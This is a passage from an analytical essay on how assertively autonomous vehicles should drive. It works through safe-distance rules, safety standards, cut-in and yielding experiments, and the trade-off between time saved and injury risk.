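The first rule requires a car to stay far enough back to stop if the one in front brakes hard. Under RSS, the minimum distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
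- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds
- b_r, the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b_f, the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

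If the assumptions hold, a rear car that starts braking as soon as the gap falls to d has just enough room to stop without hitting the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. But the proof does not apply if the front car brakes harder than b_f, or if the AV's sensors overestimate the gap by 2 metres. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to automatic braking for human drivers, likewise guarantees safety only when everyone follows the rules.

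The monitor makes this calculation separately for each nearby car and applies the strictest limit on acceleration. The limits never contradict each other, because RSS does not require a car to speed up for a driver approaching fast from behind. If it did, an AV might have to accelerate for one driver and brake for another.

### How the numbers set assertiveness

Suppose an AV is following another car and both are doing 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h). Let a be 2 metres per second squared and b_f be 8. If the AV takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is

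7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.25 = 23.1 metres

A faster response and harder braking shorten the distance considerably. The last column shows the distance when the front car is 6.9 km/h faster than the car behind, as was typical when drivers cut in on a Waymo.

| Response time | AV's braking (m/s²) | Minimum distance at equal speeds | Minimum distance if the front car is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 | 23.1 m | 19.5 m |
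| 0.2 s | 6 | 7.9 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.2 s | 8 | 3.6 m | 0 m |

Alhuraish and colleagues measured cut-ins with a median gap of 7.58 metres. When both cars travel at the same speed, that gap is about 15 metres shorter than the first row requires and 30 centimetres shorter than the second requires, but more than twice what the third requires. When the front car is faster, the gap also meets the second row's requirement. So the choice of numbers determines whether an ordinary cut-in counts as dangerous, and therefore how much room the AV gives up.

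At the bolder settings, an AV that follows at 3.6 metres has to brake at 8 metres per second squared whenever the car ahead does. The driver behind the AV may not be able to match such an emergency stop. On a wet or icy road, the AV may not manage it either, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the settings to vary with conditions.

### What the AV must do after a cut-in

Suppose a driver cuts in 7.58 metres ahead of an AV travelling at the same speed. Under the settings in the first row, the two cars were already too close lengthwise while she was in the next lane, so her sideways movement creates the danger. She has to stop moving over, the AV can keep going straight, and she is responsible if she continues and they collide. Under the settings in the third row, she has left enough room and done nothing wrong, so if she then brakes hard, the AV is responsible for stopping in time. Bolder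 settings let the AV keep its place more often but also make it responsible for more of what happens next.

Even when the driver is at fault, the AV can't just hold its position. The fifth rule requires it to find a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if she carries on as she is and restores a safe distance within a set time. The length of that time is another choice. If both cars start at 14 metres per second and she keeps her speed, an AV using the first row has to brake at about 3.6 metres per second squared to restore a safe distance in one second. Over five seconds, it needs to slow at only 0.5, which it can do by easing off the accelerator. If she is 6.9 km/h faster and stays faster, the gap becomes safe in about six seconds without any braking.

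Waymo's cars seem to slow gently when another vehicle cuts in. In Alhuraish and colleagues' data, the cars' speed typically fell by 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, an average deceleration of about 0.3 metres per second squared. Human drivers slowed by 1.4 km/h.

UN Regulation 157 requires much the same behaviour from systems that drive on motorways but can hand control back to a person. A car travelling at 50 km/h must keep at least 20.8 metres from the vehicle ahead. After a cut-in, it must restore that distance at the next opportunity "without any harsh braking", unless there is an emergency. The system must normally avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes fully, but this requirement does not apply if that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance.

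Repeated cut-ins make the AV keep falling back. Suppose it is following a car at 23.1 metres when someone cuts in 7.58 metres ahead. To restore the 23.1-metre gap and return to its old speed, the AV must fall back 15.5 metres, which delays it by 1.1 seconds. Another driver can then cut in as easily as before. If this happened every ten seconds and nobody left the lane, the AV would lose about 67 seconds in ten minutes. The delay is modest, but falling back may also make the AV miss a green light or hold up the cars behind it. With a minimum distance of 7.9 metres, a 4.5-metre car would have only 3.4 metres to spare, so few drivers would try to enter the gap.

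RSS therefore gives an AV some protection against bluffing but almost none against a driver who actually moves in. Although she would be responsible for a crash, she rarely faces that consequence because the AV must prevent the crash if it can.

### IEEE 2846

Other safety models make different assumptions about how people drive, and a regulator needs to know those assumptions to compare the models. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model must consider in a set of common situations. When an AV follows another vehicle, the model must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle might brake. At a junction, the assumptions include how quickly other road users might slow down or change direction, and how long they take to respond. The standard's description of the junction also allows for people who go out of turn.

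According to IEEE's overview, the standard states each assumption as a symbol with an upper or lower bound, without fixing the values, and sets no pass or fail criteria for particular situations. One manufacturer could assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, and another could assume 10, the limit in a German rule that the overview cites. With the other numbers from the third row, the first manufacturer's AV would keep a gap of 3.6 metres and the second's would keep 6.0. The assumptions also concern other road users. The manufacturer still chooses the AV's own response time and braking, which account for all the differences between the rows.

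IEEE's working group reviewed 30 documents to find realistic values, and the range it found shows why agreement is difficult. Pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 for someone running. A person standing 3 metres from the AV's lane would reach it in 2 seconds at the lower speed and in a quarter of a second at the higher one, so an AV that allowed for the higher speed could hardly drive past a pavement.

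Two later projects add to the standard. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* describes ways to choose values for a particular road and situation. According to IEEE's *WG* page, the working group has also completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025. None of these documents guarantees that a system is safe, and the standard leaves out sensor and prediction errors.

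### Comparison with an attentive driver

Another approach is to ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the same crash. Waymo's reference driver, called NIEON, is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company tests its software and a model of this driver in the same conflicts and compares their collisions and injuries. The model's response times come from people who were watching the road when a conflict began.

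Waymo still has to choose numbers under this approach, because it can make the test stricter by changing the model's settings. The company uses a different benchmark for conflicts with vehicles than for those with pedestrians and cyclists. The tests cover only conflicts in which the AV has to respond to somebody else, so they are of little use for judging whether its own merging is too bold.

Judging AVs against a human driver can also set a lenient standard where AVs perform best. Suppose two cars are travelling at 14 metres per second, 7.58 metres apart, when the front one brakes at 8 metres per second squared. An attentive driver who takes 0.75 seconds to respond covers 10.5 metres before her brakes take effect, so she crashes even if she brakes equally hard. An AV that brakes equally hard but responds in 0.2 seconds stops with 4.8 metres to spare. If the AV crashed, it would still meet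 the human standard, because the attentive driver would have crashed too.

UN Regulation 157 also uses reference drivers. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provided two models to separate crashes that the system should prevent from those it can only make less severe. Such models can give very different predictions of what a competent and careful driver would do. In replays of 38 real near-crashes involving cut-ins, one model from the regulation crashed in three cases where the human drivers had avoided a crash, while another braked much earlier than the human drivers had.

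The newer UN rules for fully automated driving require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, UN News reports, but do not specify a single model. Britain's proposed wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) allows either a reference driver or an approach based on the system's behaviour. Under another UNECE draft, manufacturers would explain their choice, and no approach would be presumed better. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The rules are not yet final either; the United Nations (2026) sent them to member countries on 30 July, and they take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

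Recordings of human driving can also reveal whether an AV is too cautious. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to grade the difficulty of simulated ones. The hardest required more braking than human drivers had used in 99% of the recordings. The researchers ran 36 cut-ins three times each with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It never crashed, but it over-reacted 81% of the time, which a test that counted only crashes would have missed. Its caution did not make it safe in general, since it crashed in 56% of runs in which it had to respond to a left-turning car.

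### Blame, caution and intimidation

An AV can follow RSS and still hurt somebody. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red crossing signal while an AV approaches on green. The AV can assume she will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If she steps out when it is too close to stop, the AV is "not responsible". Suppose she steps out 12 metres ahead of an AV doing 14 metres per second. Even if it responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it hits her at about 25 km/h. If it had slowed to 10 metres per second beforehand, it would have stopped with more than 3 metres to spare.

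The fifth rule does not help her, because it applies only after she has stepped out. RSS is defensible here, since an AV that slowed down for every person waiting at a red light would hold up traffic all day. Still, avoiding blame should be the minimum. An AV's planner can add caution where a mistake is likely, such as near a school. UN Regulation 157 requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians and cars that may cut in.

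More cautious assumptions can make the AV freeze again. If b_f is infinite, the AV must treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, and the minimum distance in the first row grows from 23.1 to 35.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that driving also becomes unnaturally defensive if the AV assumes that a car is speeding towards it from behind every building.

Even under less extreme assumptions, merging is difficult because the AV has to leave enough room for the driver behind it. If that driver takes one second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, they need 24.1 metres at 14 metres per second. With 4.5 metres for the AV itself and 7.9 metres in front of it, the AV needs a gap of 36.5 metres. In a lane carrying 1,800 cars an hour at that speed, the average gap is 23.5 metres. The AV would have to wait for an unusually long gap or get another driver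 to open one, while human drivers cut in ahead of it and leave it only 7.58 metres. Part of this difference is justified, because the AV responds faster than the driver behind it.

A minimum distance also does little to prevent intimidation. The third row of the table would allow an AV travelling at 50 km/h to follow 3.6 metres, or a quarter of a second, behind another driver. The AV might be able to stop every time, but the driver can't know that, and many people would speed up or change lanes to get away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a margin of 50 centimetres for a pedestrian standing on a residential street, so an AV could drive straight at her and stop half a metre short without breaking the limit.

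UN Regulation 157 goes further by limiting how much the system can inconvenience other drivers. When the system changes lanes, it must try not to make an approaching vehicle slow down. If traffic makes this unavoidable and no more specific traffic rule applies, it must not force the other vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The regulation also rules out tailgating by requiring a following distance of 20.8 metres at 50 km/h. This protects the driver ahead from intimidation, but the gap is large enough for another car, which makes it easier for others to cut in.

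## Ways to discourage exploitation without dangerous driving

An AV must brake for a driver who has already moved into its path, so any deterrent must either dissuade her before she commits to the move or impose a consequence afterwards. The deterrent will also affect drivers who merely misjudged a gap.

### A small chance of not yielding

In theory, an AV could discourage people from pushing ahead by occasionally refusing to yield. Fox and colleagues used Sequential Chicken, their model of two road users whose paths are about to cross, to work out how often it should do this. The model divides each path into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, both road users simultaneously choose to go slow, moving one box, or fast, moving two. They can't stop, swerve or signal. Going slow loses time, but if both are in the last two boxes at once, they crash.

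Let V(y, x) be the results that the AV and the human can expect when the AV is y boxes from the crossing point and the human is x boxes away. Then

V(y, x) = value of {V(y−1, x−1), V(y−1, x−2), V(y−2, x−1), V(y−2, x−2)}

The four terms are the positions that the two sides' choices of speed can lead to. The "value" is what each side gets on average if both choose their speeds according to a Nash equilibrium. A computer works backwards from the positions where the game is over because somebody has got through or both have crashed.

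Suppose both sides are three boxes away, a turn lasts one second, going slow loses half a second, and a crash is as bad as losing 100 seconds. If one side goes fast and the other slow, the fast one gets through first. If both choose the same speed, they crash on this turn or the next. Let q be the chance that the other side goes slow. The average loss is 100(1 − q) seconds for going fast and 100q + 0.5 seconds for going slow. These are equal when q is 0.4975, so each side goes slow just under half the time, and they crash about half the time.

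That is a terrible position for both sides, so each has good reason to slow down sooner. The chance that a player yields on any one turn starts low and rises towards a half as the two get closer. The total chance that a player has yielded keeps growing but never quite reaches 100%, and the remaining chance that they won't yield is the credible threat. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, argue that this threat is enough to make some pedestrians give way while nearly all encounters end safely. In their model, the side that would suffer more in a crash also yields more often. That may describe how people behave around heavy vehicles, but it is an unattractive principle for designing such vehicles.

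Soni and Fox published the first test of the model with a real AV in April 2026. (Rakshit Soni is not the Soni who led the Dutch roadside experiment.) Their small vehicle carried one passenger and moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, or 0.7 km/h. Its software treated a crash as equivalent to losing 100 seconds and chose between full and half speed every half second. Twenty-seven pedestrians crossed its path 20 times each, stepping on every floor tile so that they walked about 3.5 times slower than usual. The passenger held down a handle throughout, and releasing it cut the power.

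The recordings contained 572 contested states, moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian won 57% of these. That figure is poor evidence of how well the threat worked, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split. Soni and Fox also had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so they could not show that the threat made anyone more careful.

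The pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the model fitted their behavior best if a collision was as bad for them as losing only 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions of seconds in real traffic. The vehicle was moving so slowly that it could hardly have hurt anyone, and the pedestrians knew that the passenger would intervene. The model also counts a near miss as a collision if the vehicle and pedestrian are in the same box, so the 3 seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of having a vehicle come close.

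The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians said afterwards they had been testing the human operator and would not have been so aggressive otherwise. They were sure somebody would stop the vehicle, so its threat did not deter them.

### Why the threat has to be cheap

Even a tiny chance of not yielding adds up across a fleet. If the wait is 4 seconds and a crash is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds, the threshold T/C is 0.0004. AVs that only just met this threshold would refuse to yield about 400 times a day if they faced a million contests daily. Waymo's cars gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, so 20 contests per ride would make about a million.

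Most of those 400 cases would end with the other driver braking, but if one driver in ten didn't brake, there would be 40 crashes a day, or about 14,600 a year. Those crashes would often involve drivers who had not noticed the AV or had misjudged its speed, because a threat deters only people who are paying attention. The threat would also be nearly invisible, since a driver who had two contests a day with AVs would wait more than three years, on average, to see one hold its course.

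A milder penalty can work if it comes more often. Suppose that waiting costs a driver 4 seconds. If she tries to go first and the AV gives way, she loses nothing, but if it holds its place, she loses L seconds in total. Trying is a bad bet if the AV holds its place more often than 4/L:

| If the AV holds its place, the driver | Total loss (L) | How often it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Has to stop sharply and then wait | 6 seconds | 67% |
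| Also loses her turn to another car | 12 seconds | 33% |
| Crashes | 10,000 seconds | 0.04% |

An AV can hold its place without risking a crash if it acts early enough that both cars can still stop. At a four-way stop, it can start promptly and edge forward, then stop if another driver goes anyway. In a queue, it can close up to its minimum safe distance before anyone begins to move over, which leaves less room to cut in. Closing up after a driver has started to move over would be dangerous, and it would punish someone who has misjudged the gap.

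Sounding the horn is even simpler, and may work because people dislike being publicly rebuked. But it is easy to overuse. An honest driver may not know what she did wrong, and residents near a busy junction would hear every honk. None of these measures stops a driver who is willing to drive into the junction anyway, but they delay a driver who made a mistake by only a few seconds.

### Yielding that depends on the other driver

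An AV can also use contingent yielding, which means deciding whether to yield based on what the other driver has just done. Suppose ten drivers are queuing across from an AV at a four-way stop, and the first goes when it is the AV's turn. An AV that always yields may wait for all ten, losing 40 seconds if each takes 4. An AV that yields contingently lets the first driver through because she is already in the junction, then goes before the second, who has only started to roll forward. It loses 4 seconds, and the second driver gains nothing by copying the first.

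In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of AV in virtual reality. Of the 56 New Yorkers with driving licences they recruited, 50 finished and six dropped out with motion sickness. Each participant drove through an intersection with yield signs 12 times, meeting each kind of AV in four situations. The AV matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time.

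The always-yield car slowed to a crawl until it reached the intersection. The never-yield car drove straight through. The responsive car used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers, and kept slowing down and rechecking until the network indicated that it could cross. In three situations, the rules gave the AV right of way for half of the participants and the human right of way for the other half. In the fourth situation, priority was unclear for both groups.

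The driving data appear in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, a 2026 analysis of the same experiment. Its counts give the share of encounters in which the human driver went first:

| Who had right of way | Always-yield AV | Responsive AV | Never-yield AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 72% (54 of 75) | 45% (34 of 75) | 4% (3 of 71) |
| Human driver | 81% (61 of 75) | 69% (52 of 75) | 5% (4 of 74) |
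| Unclear | 73% (36 of 49) | 60% (30 of 50) | 6% (3 of 50) |

The responsive car kept its turn about twice as often as the always-yield car (55% versus 28%) and still usually let human drivers go when it was their turn. The never-yield car kept nearly all of its own turns but exploited human drivers by taking nearly all of theirs.

Participants preferred the responsive car. On five-point scales, they rated encounters with it as 0.49 points less stressful than those with the always-yield car and 0.78 points less stressful than those with the never-yield car. They also felt more relaxed with it. They hesitated more with the always-yield car than with either of the others, which suggests that extra yielding can make encounters harder for the people it is meant to help.

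These results support contingent yielding as a way to share the road, but they are only indirect evidence that it discourages exploitation. All the cars looked alike and appeared in random order, so nobody could learn which ones would let them push in. A better test would have people meet the same recognisable AV for weeks. The network had also learned from particular drivers, and Yang and colleagues expect it to do less well where driving customs differ.

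Many drivers who seem to take an AV's turn may simply misunderstand who has priority. Only four of the 50 participants mentioned the rule about yielding to the right when asked how they decide whether to yield. Many believed that a car turning left should wait for one going straight. When the responsive AV had priority, the human went first in 17 of 25 encounters if the AV was turning left and the human was going straight, but in only 7 of 25 if both were going straight. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with people following the wrong rule in good faith.

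An AV cannot tell whether a driver is greedy or mistaken, so it should respond in a way that is fair to both. It can go promptly before the next car, which takes nothing from anyone, but it should not refuse to yield to a driver later because she once went out of turn. Drivers can also exploit contingent yielding. If an AV yields to anyone already in the junction, a driver who knows this can enter sooner.

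### Showing intent through motion

Some contests happen because neither driver can tell what the other will do. Twelve of Yang and colleagues' participants commented on the always-yield car, and several found it confusing. One said it moved at such a slow, constant speed that he couldn't tell whether it would wait for him. Another called it "pushy aggressive", because drivers who creep forward like that usually want others to hurry up. A third recalled that he and a Waymo in San Francisco would sometimes both stop and wait for up to 30 seconds.

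An AV that is going to yield should therefore slow down early and firmly. Suppose it and another car are both 40 metres from a junction and travelling at 10 metres per second, so both would arrive in 4 seconds. If the AV brakes at 1 metre per second squared for the first two seconds, it is on course to arrive only 0.75 seconds after the other car, a gap the other driver may not notice. If it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared for those two seconds, it is on course to arrive 3 seconds after the other car, and the other driver can see that she should go.

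The same reasoning applies when it is the AV's turn. An AV that slows down in case somebody pulls out signals that it is yielding, and it can avoid sending that signal by keeping its speed. If it is below the speed limit and can still stop, it can also speed up slightly. In the example, gaining 1.5 metres per second over a second and a half would put the AV about 4 metres ahead by the time it reached the junction. In the Delft merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, a projected lead of 4 metres multiplied a driver's odds of going first by about 100.

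Small changes in speed do not always influence people. *In the driver's mind*, a 2024 study, examined how people decide whether to overtake when a car is coming the other way. The oncoming car's pattern of acceleration had no significant effect on how long drivers took to decide (p = 0.35). They may have too little time to notice a subtle change, or may pay more attention to distance, which did have a clear effect.

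Signalling through motion also doesn't help against a driver who understands the signal and ignores it. Some participants found the never-yield car easy to deal with because it was clearly going to go, but 20 of the 50 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. A clear signal is useful only if the manoeuvre behind it is reasonable. The advantage of a clear signal over a threat is that it does honest drivers no harm and helps them avoid the mistake.

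### Hiding or marking the car

If people exploit AVs because they know the cars will yield, a company could make its cars look ordinary. This idea dates back to at least 2016. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), a study of people harassing a car that appeared to have no driver, cites an Observer story from that year. According to its headline, the first self-driving cars would be unmarked to prevent bullying.

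The most direct support comes from the Chinese field test reported in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Drivers who trusted AVs followed one more closely than a human-driven car, and sceptics kept further back. When the two cars looked alike, following distances did not differ significantly. The paper concludes that the drivers were responding to their trust in the technology, not to how the car drove.

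However, the experiment had only ten drivers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of driving style. It also tested following behaviour rather than contested gaps, and the TRL experiment found no effect of recognisability on the size of such gaps.

Hiding an AV would also hide its reputation for being assertive, if it has one. *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) tested this with 95 people in a driving simulator. At T-junctions, participants had to give way to main-road traffic that included AVs driving either aggressively or defensively. When people could recognise the AVs, they left larger gaps in front of them if all the AVs were aggressive than if some or all were defensive. They did not do this with human drivers in the same traffic.

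When people could not recognise the AVs, the effect reversed, and they accepted smaller gaps in traffic with aggressive AVs than in traffic with defensive ones. This is possibly because aggressive cars leave fewer large gaps, so drivers who don't know why the traffic is so tight accept smaller ones. People seem to give assertive AVs more room only if they can see which cars are assertive.

Companies therefore gain from making assertive cars easy to recognise and timid ones hard to recognise. But the larger gaps did not appear in the mixed traffic in Reddy and colleagues' experiment, so an assertive fleet may lose its advantage if drivers cannot tell its cars from a timid competitor's. In that case, a company's own colours might help it more than a general sign for AVs.

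Marking a car as self-driving may not attract many cut-ins. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports a road test for NHTSA that consisted of 48 trips on Maryland highways in 2019, in a Cadillac with a person at the wheel. The car looked ordinary on some trips, and on others it had "self-driving" signs, a pod on the roof and an illuminated panel reading either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

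| | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars moving in ahead that left under 0.6 seconds | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| Following cars that tailgated | 11.1% | 14.1% | 9.8% |

The differences in cut-ins were in the direction that exploitation would produce, but they were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for "Automation ON" compared with no signs runs from 2 percentage points fewer close cut-ins to 7 more, so a real increase is possible. Drivers tailgated significantly less when the panel read "ON" than when it read "OFF", but this was one of many comparisons. They also changed to a lane further from the marked car more often, in 4.8% of passes compared with 2.5%.

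The signs had a much larger effect on attention. About 30% of passing drivers looked at the marked car for more than two seconds, compared with 3% for the unmarked one, and people in 28 passing cars seemed to photograph it. Looking away from the road for that long is dangerous. No company was testing AVs in the area at the time, so the staring would probably fade as they became familiar. But these drivers had also had no chance to learn that AVs yield, so the test is weak evidence about a city where robotaxis are common.

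There is still a good case for marking AVs. A driver waiting for a wave or a nod should know that nobody is there to give one, and a police officer at a crash needs to know whom to address. Jenness and colleagues suggest that a distinctive appearance could give other drivers accurate expectations of how the car will behave. Even if AVs are unmarked, people may guess which cars they are. Participants in *In the driver's mind* were moderately confident that the AVs and human-driven cars behaved differently, although the two behaved identically.

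Hiding that a vehicle is autonomous punishes nobody, but it withholds that information from all drivers, not only from the few who would exploit it. Some cautious drivers would have given an AV more room if they had recognized it. Hiding is also impractical for today's robotaxis, which have conspicuous sensors and often an empty driver's seat.

### Recording and reporting drivers

AVs already film the traffic around them, so a company could send the police a recording whenever a driver takes an AV's turn. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* lists a 2019 American patent application for the first step, a system that detects the bullying of AVs. In principle the deterrent is strong, because a $200 fine for even 1 in 9,000 such manoeuvres would outweigh a saving of 4 seconds. Unlike a threat not to yield, reporting drivers doesn't require the AV to do anything risky.

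Fines based on AV reports, like any fines, would do little about merging, where taking a gap is usually legal. The software could also report more innocent drivers than exploiters, because honest drivers are far more common. Suppose drivers exploit AVs in 2% of a million contests a day. If the software correctly flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it would produce 16,000 correct reports and 49,000 false ones, so about three-quarters of its reports would be false.

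The software could identify exploitative drivers more reliably by looking for repeated behaviour. If it flagged a driver only after five suspicious manoeuvres in 20 encounters, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 400 honest drivers and catch 97% of those who exploited AVs half the time. These figures assume that the software's errors are independent, which they might not be. For example, a commuter who misunderstands who has priority at a junction could make the same mistake there every morning.

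Finding such patterns also requires the company to record when and where its cars meet every number plate, including the plates of people who have done nothing wrong. Over a year, that could reveal where somebody works, worships or sees a doctor. Many people would reasonably consider this too much surveillance to save a robotaxi a few seconds. The plate also identifies the car rather than the driver. And the company would be acting as a witness in disputes where it has a commercial interest.

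A narrower scheme would keep a recording only when another driver forced the AV to brake hard or swerve, and delete all others immediately. A person could review the recording before anyone contacted the driver, and the first response could be a letter explaining who had right of way. This would miss most everyday exploitation, which only makes the AV brake gently, but it would focus on the cases where somebody might have been hurt.

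## The arguments for giving way and for holding position

Writing to a driver who forced an AV to brake hard leaves open how the AV should have driven. Some people think it should hold its place whenever it has the right to, and others think it should give way whenever there is doubt. Both views rest partly on factual claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### The case for assertiveness

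The argument for holding position has four premises:

1. An overcautious AV delays its passengers and the traffic behind it.
2. It surprises drivers who expect normal behaviour, and some of them hit it.
3. It rewards people who push in.
4. It makes robotaxis slower and less popular, so they take longer to replace human drivers, who crash more.

If these are true, an AV should keep its place whenever it may do so and can still avoid a crash.

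The claim about delay has good support, and excessive caution still occurs. In another part of the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, the AV stopped more than 5 metres away in 165 of the 168 runs in which it stopped for another vehicle. The researchers consider 1 to 3 metres normal. However, the AV ran open-source software, so Waymo's cars may do better.

The evidence on surprise is mixed. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 AV crashes and found that 33% were rear-end crashes with a stopped vehicle in front and 11% with a slowing one. These shares make caution look dangerous, but per mile, other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-end human-driven cars.

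Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of abrupt braking in crashes involving AVs from several companies. AVs hit from behind were stationary 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars hit from behind. Jang sees no sign here that the AVs' driving style led people to hit them. But a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit, so the figures don't rule out that the AVs' driving style contributed.

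Jang's figures for other crashes fit the surprise argument better. The AV was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars, and in 42% of crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, compared with 5%. The other drivers may have expected the AV to keep moving. But AVs would produce the same pattern if they stopped because they detected a careless driver approaching, or if they were robotaxis picking up passengers at the kerb.

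Always yielding clearly rewards people who push in. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the car that always yielded lost most of its turns. Whether people learn to exploit this is less certain, because experiments on the gaps people accept have had conflicting results.

The argument about popularity could outweigh the other three. In the IIHS study, according to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year at Waymo's rate, and a bolder style raises that rate by 10%. That adds about 26 crashes a year. If the style also attracts enough riders to move 10 million more miles a year from human drivers to AVs, it prevents about as many crashes as it adds.

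But no published study seems to show that caution limits demand by even that much. Some new riders would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Waymo's cars also drive nearly half their miles empty, so replacing one mile of private driving takes almost two robotaxi miles. This cuts the benefit from 2.8 crashes prevented per million miles to about 1.5. The advantage also varies by city. According to IIHS, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

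Boldness could slow the spread of AVs if it leads to a notorious crash. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Neither AV was competing with a human driver for a gap, but the public would probably have been less forgiving if one had been.

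### The case for deference

The argument for giving way also has four premises:

1. The people an AV puts at risk did not agree to it.
2. The AV cannot tell an exploiter from someone who is confused, late or impaired.
3. Seconds and injuries are different kinds of loss.
4. The company gains from the time saved while other people carry the risk.

If these are true, an AV should give way whenever it is unsure what the other person will do.

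Nobody agreed to the risk from assertive AVs, but pedestrians didn't agree to the risk from human drivers either. Ordinary driving is acceptable partly because most people who impose the risk also bear it and benefit from being able to drive. A cyclist who never takes a robotaxi gets much less in return. Still, drivers stuck behind a timid AV did not agree to wait, so the lack of consent supports limiting the risk rather than requiring AVs always to yield.

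The best-supported claim is that an AV cannot read people's motives. Yang and colleagues' experiment suggested that many people who take an AV's turn may think the turn is theirs. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, concede that software cannot be expected to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life. But an AV doesn't need to know anyone's motive to start promptly when its turn comes, because starting promptly harms neither honest nor greedy drivers.

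The claim about who gains is only partly true, because passengers and the drivers behind also save time, and a company pays for crashes its cars cause. The claim is strongest when the AV is empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty AV. In a sample of 87 crashes involving empty AVs, about 12 injured people, who must all have been outside the AV.

### Hours against injuries

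If a fleet has a million contests a day and saves 4 seconds in each by holding its place, it saves about 1,100 hours a day. How many added injuries could this justify?

Injuries can be measured in hours too. If a broken arm is as bad as losing 1,000 waking hours, or about two months, the time saved each day would offset 1.1 broken arms. A death 40 years early takes away about 234,000 waking hours, so the time saved would offset one death caused by the fleet every seven months.

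This calculation is wrong however we value life, because most of the time it counts as saved is taken from other people. When the AV goes first, its passenger gains 4 seconds and the other driver loses 4. If nobody else is waiting, the total saving is zero, so it cannot justify any added injuries. Holding position produces a net saving only if yielding would make both cars hesitate, or if more people are waiting behind the AV than behind the other car. With one passenger in the AV, three drivers behind it and one driver behind the other car, holding position saves the people on the AV's side a total of 16 seconds and delays those on the other side by a total of 8.

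Even if all 1,100 hours were a real saving, 1.1 injuries would be a lot. If each of Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily rides in California takes 10 miles of driving, including empty miles, and involves 20 contests, the fleet drives about 510,000 miles and has about a million contests a day. At 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, it would have 0.65 crashes a day. Adding 1.1 injury crashes would raise the rate to 3.4 per million miles, which is 15% below the human rate instead of 68%, to save 4 seconds per contest.

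The answer also depends on who saves the time and who gets hurt. Someone who saves 4 seconds in each of two contests a day for 50 years gains about 41 hours. At 1.1 injuries per million contests, she also has a 4% chance of breaking an arm. She might reasonably accept that risk to save the time, but a cyclist has no reason to accept it when somebody else saves the time.

Societies accept some risk to save time. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that setting a speed limit means implicitly weighing acceptable risk against traffic flow. But most people who face the risk from a 50 km/h limit also get somewhere faster because of it. A small added risk may be defensible when drivers share the time saved. There is almost no case for adding risk to pedestrians and cyclists so that a robotaxi can reach its next pickup sooner, especially when it is empty.

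### Distributing risk in path planning

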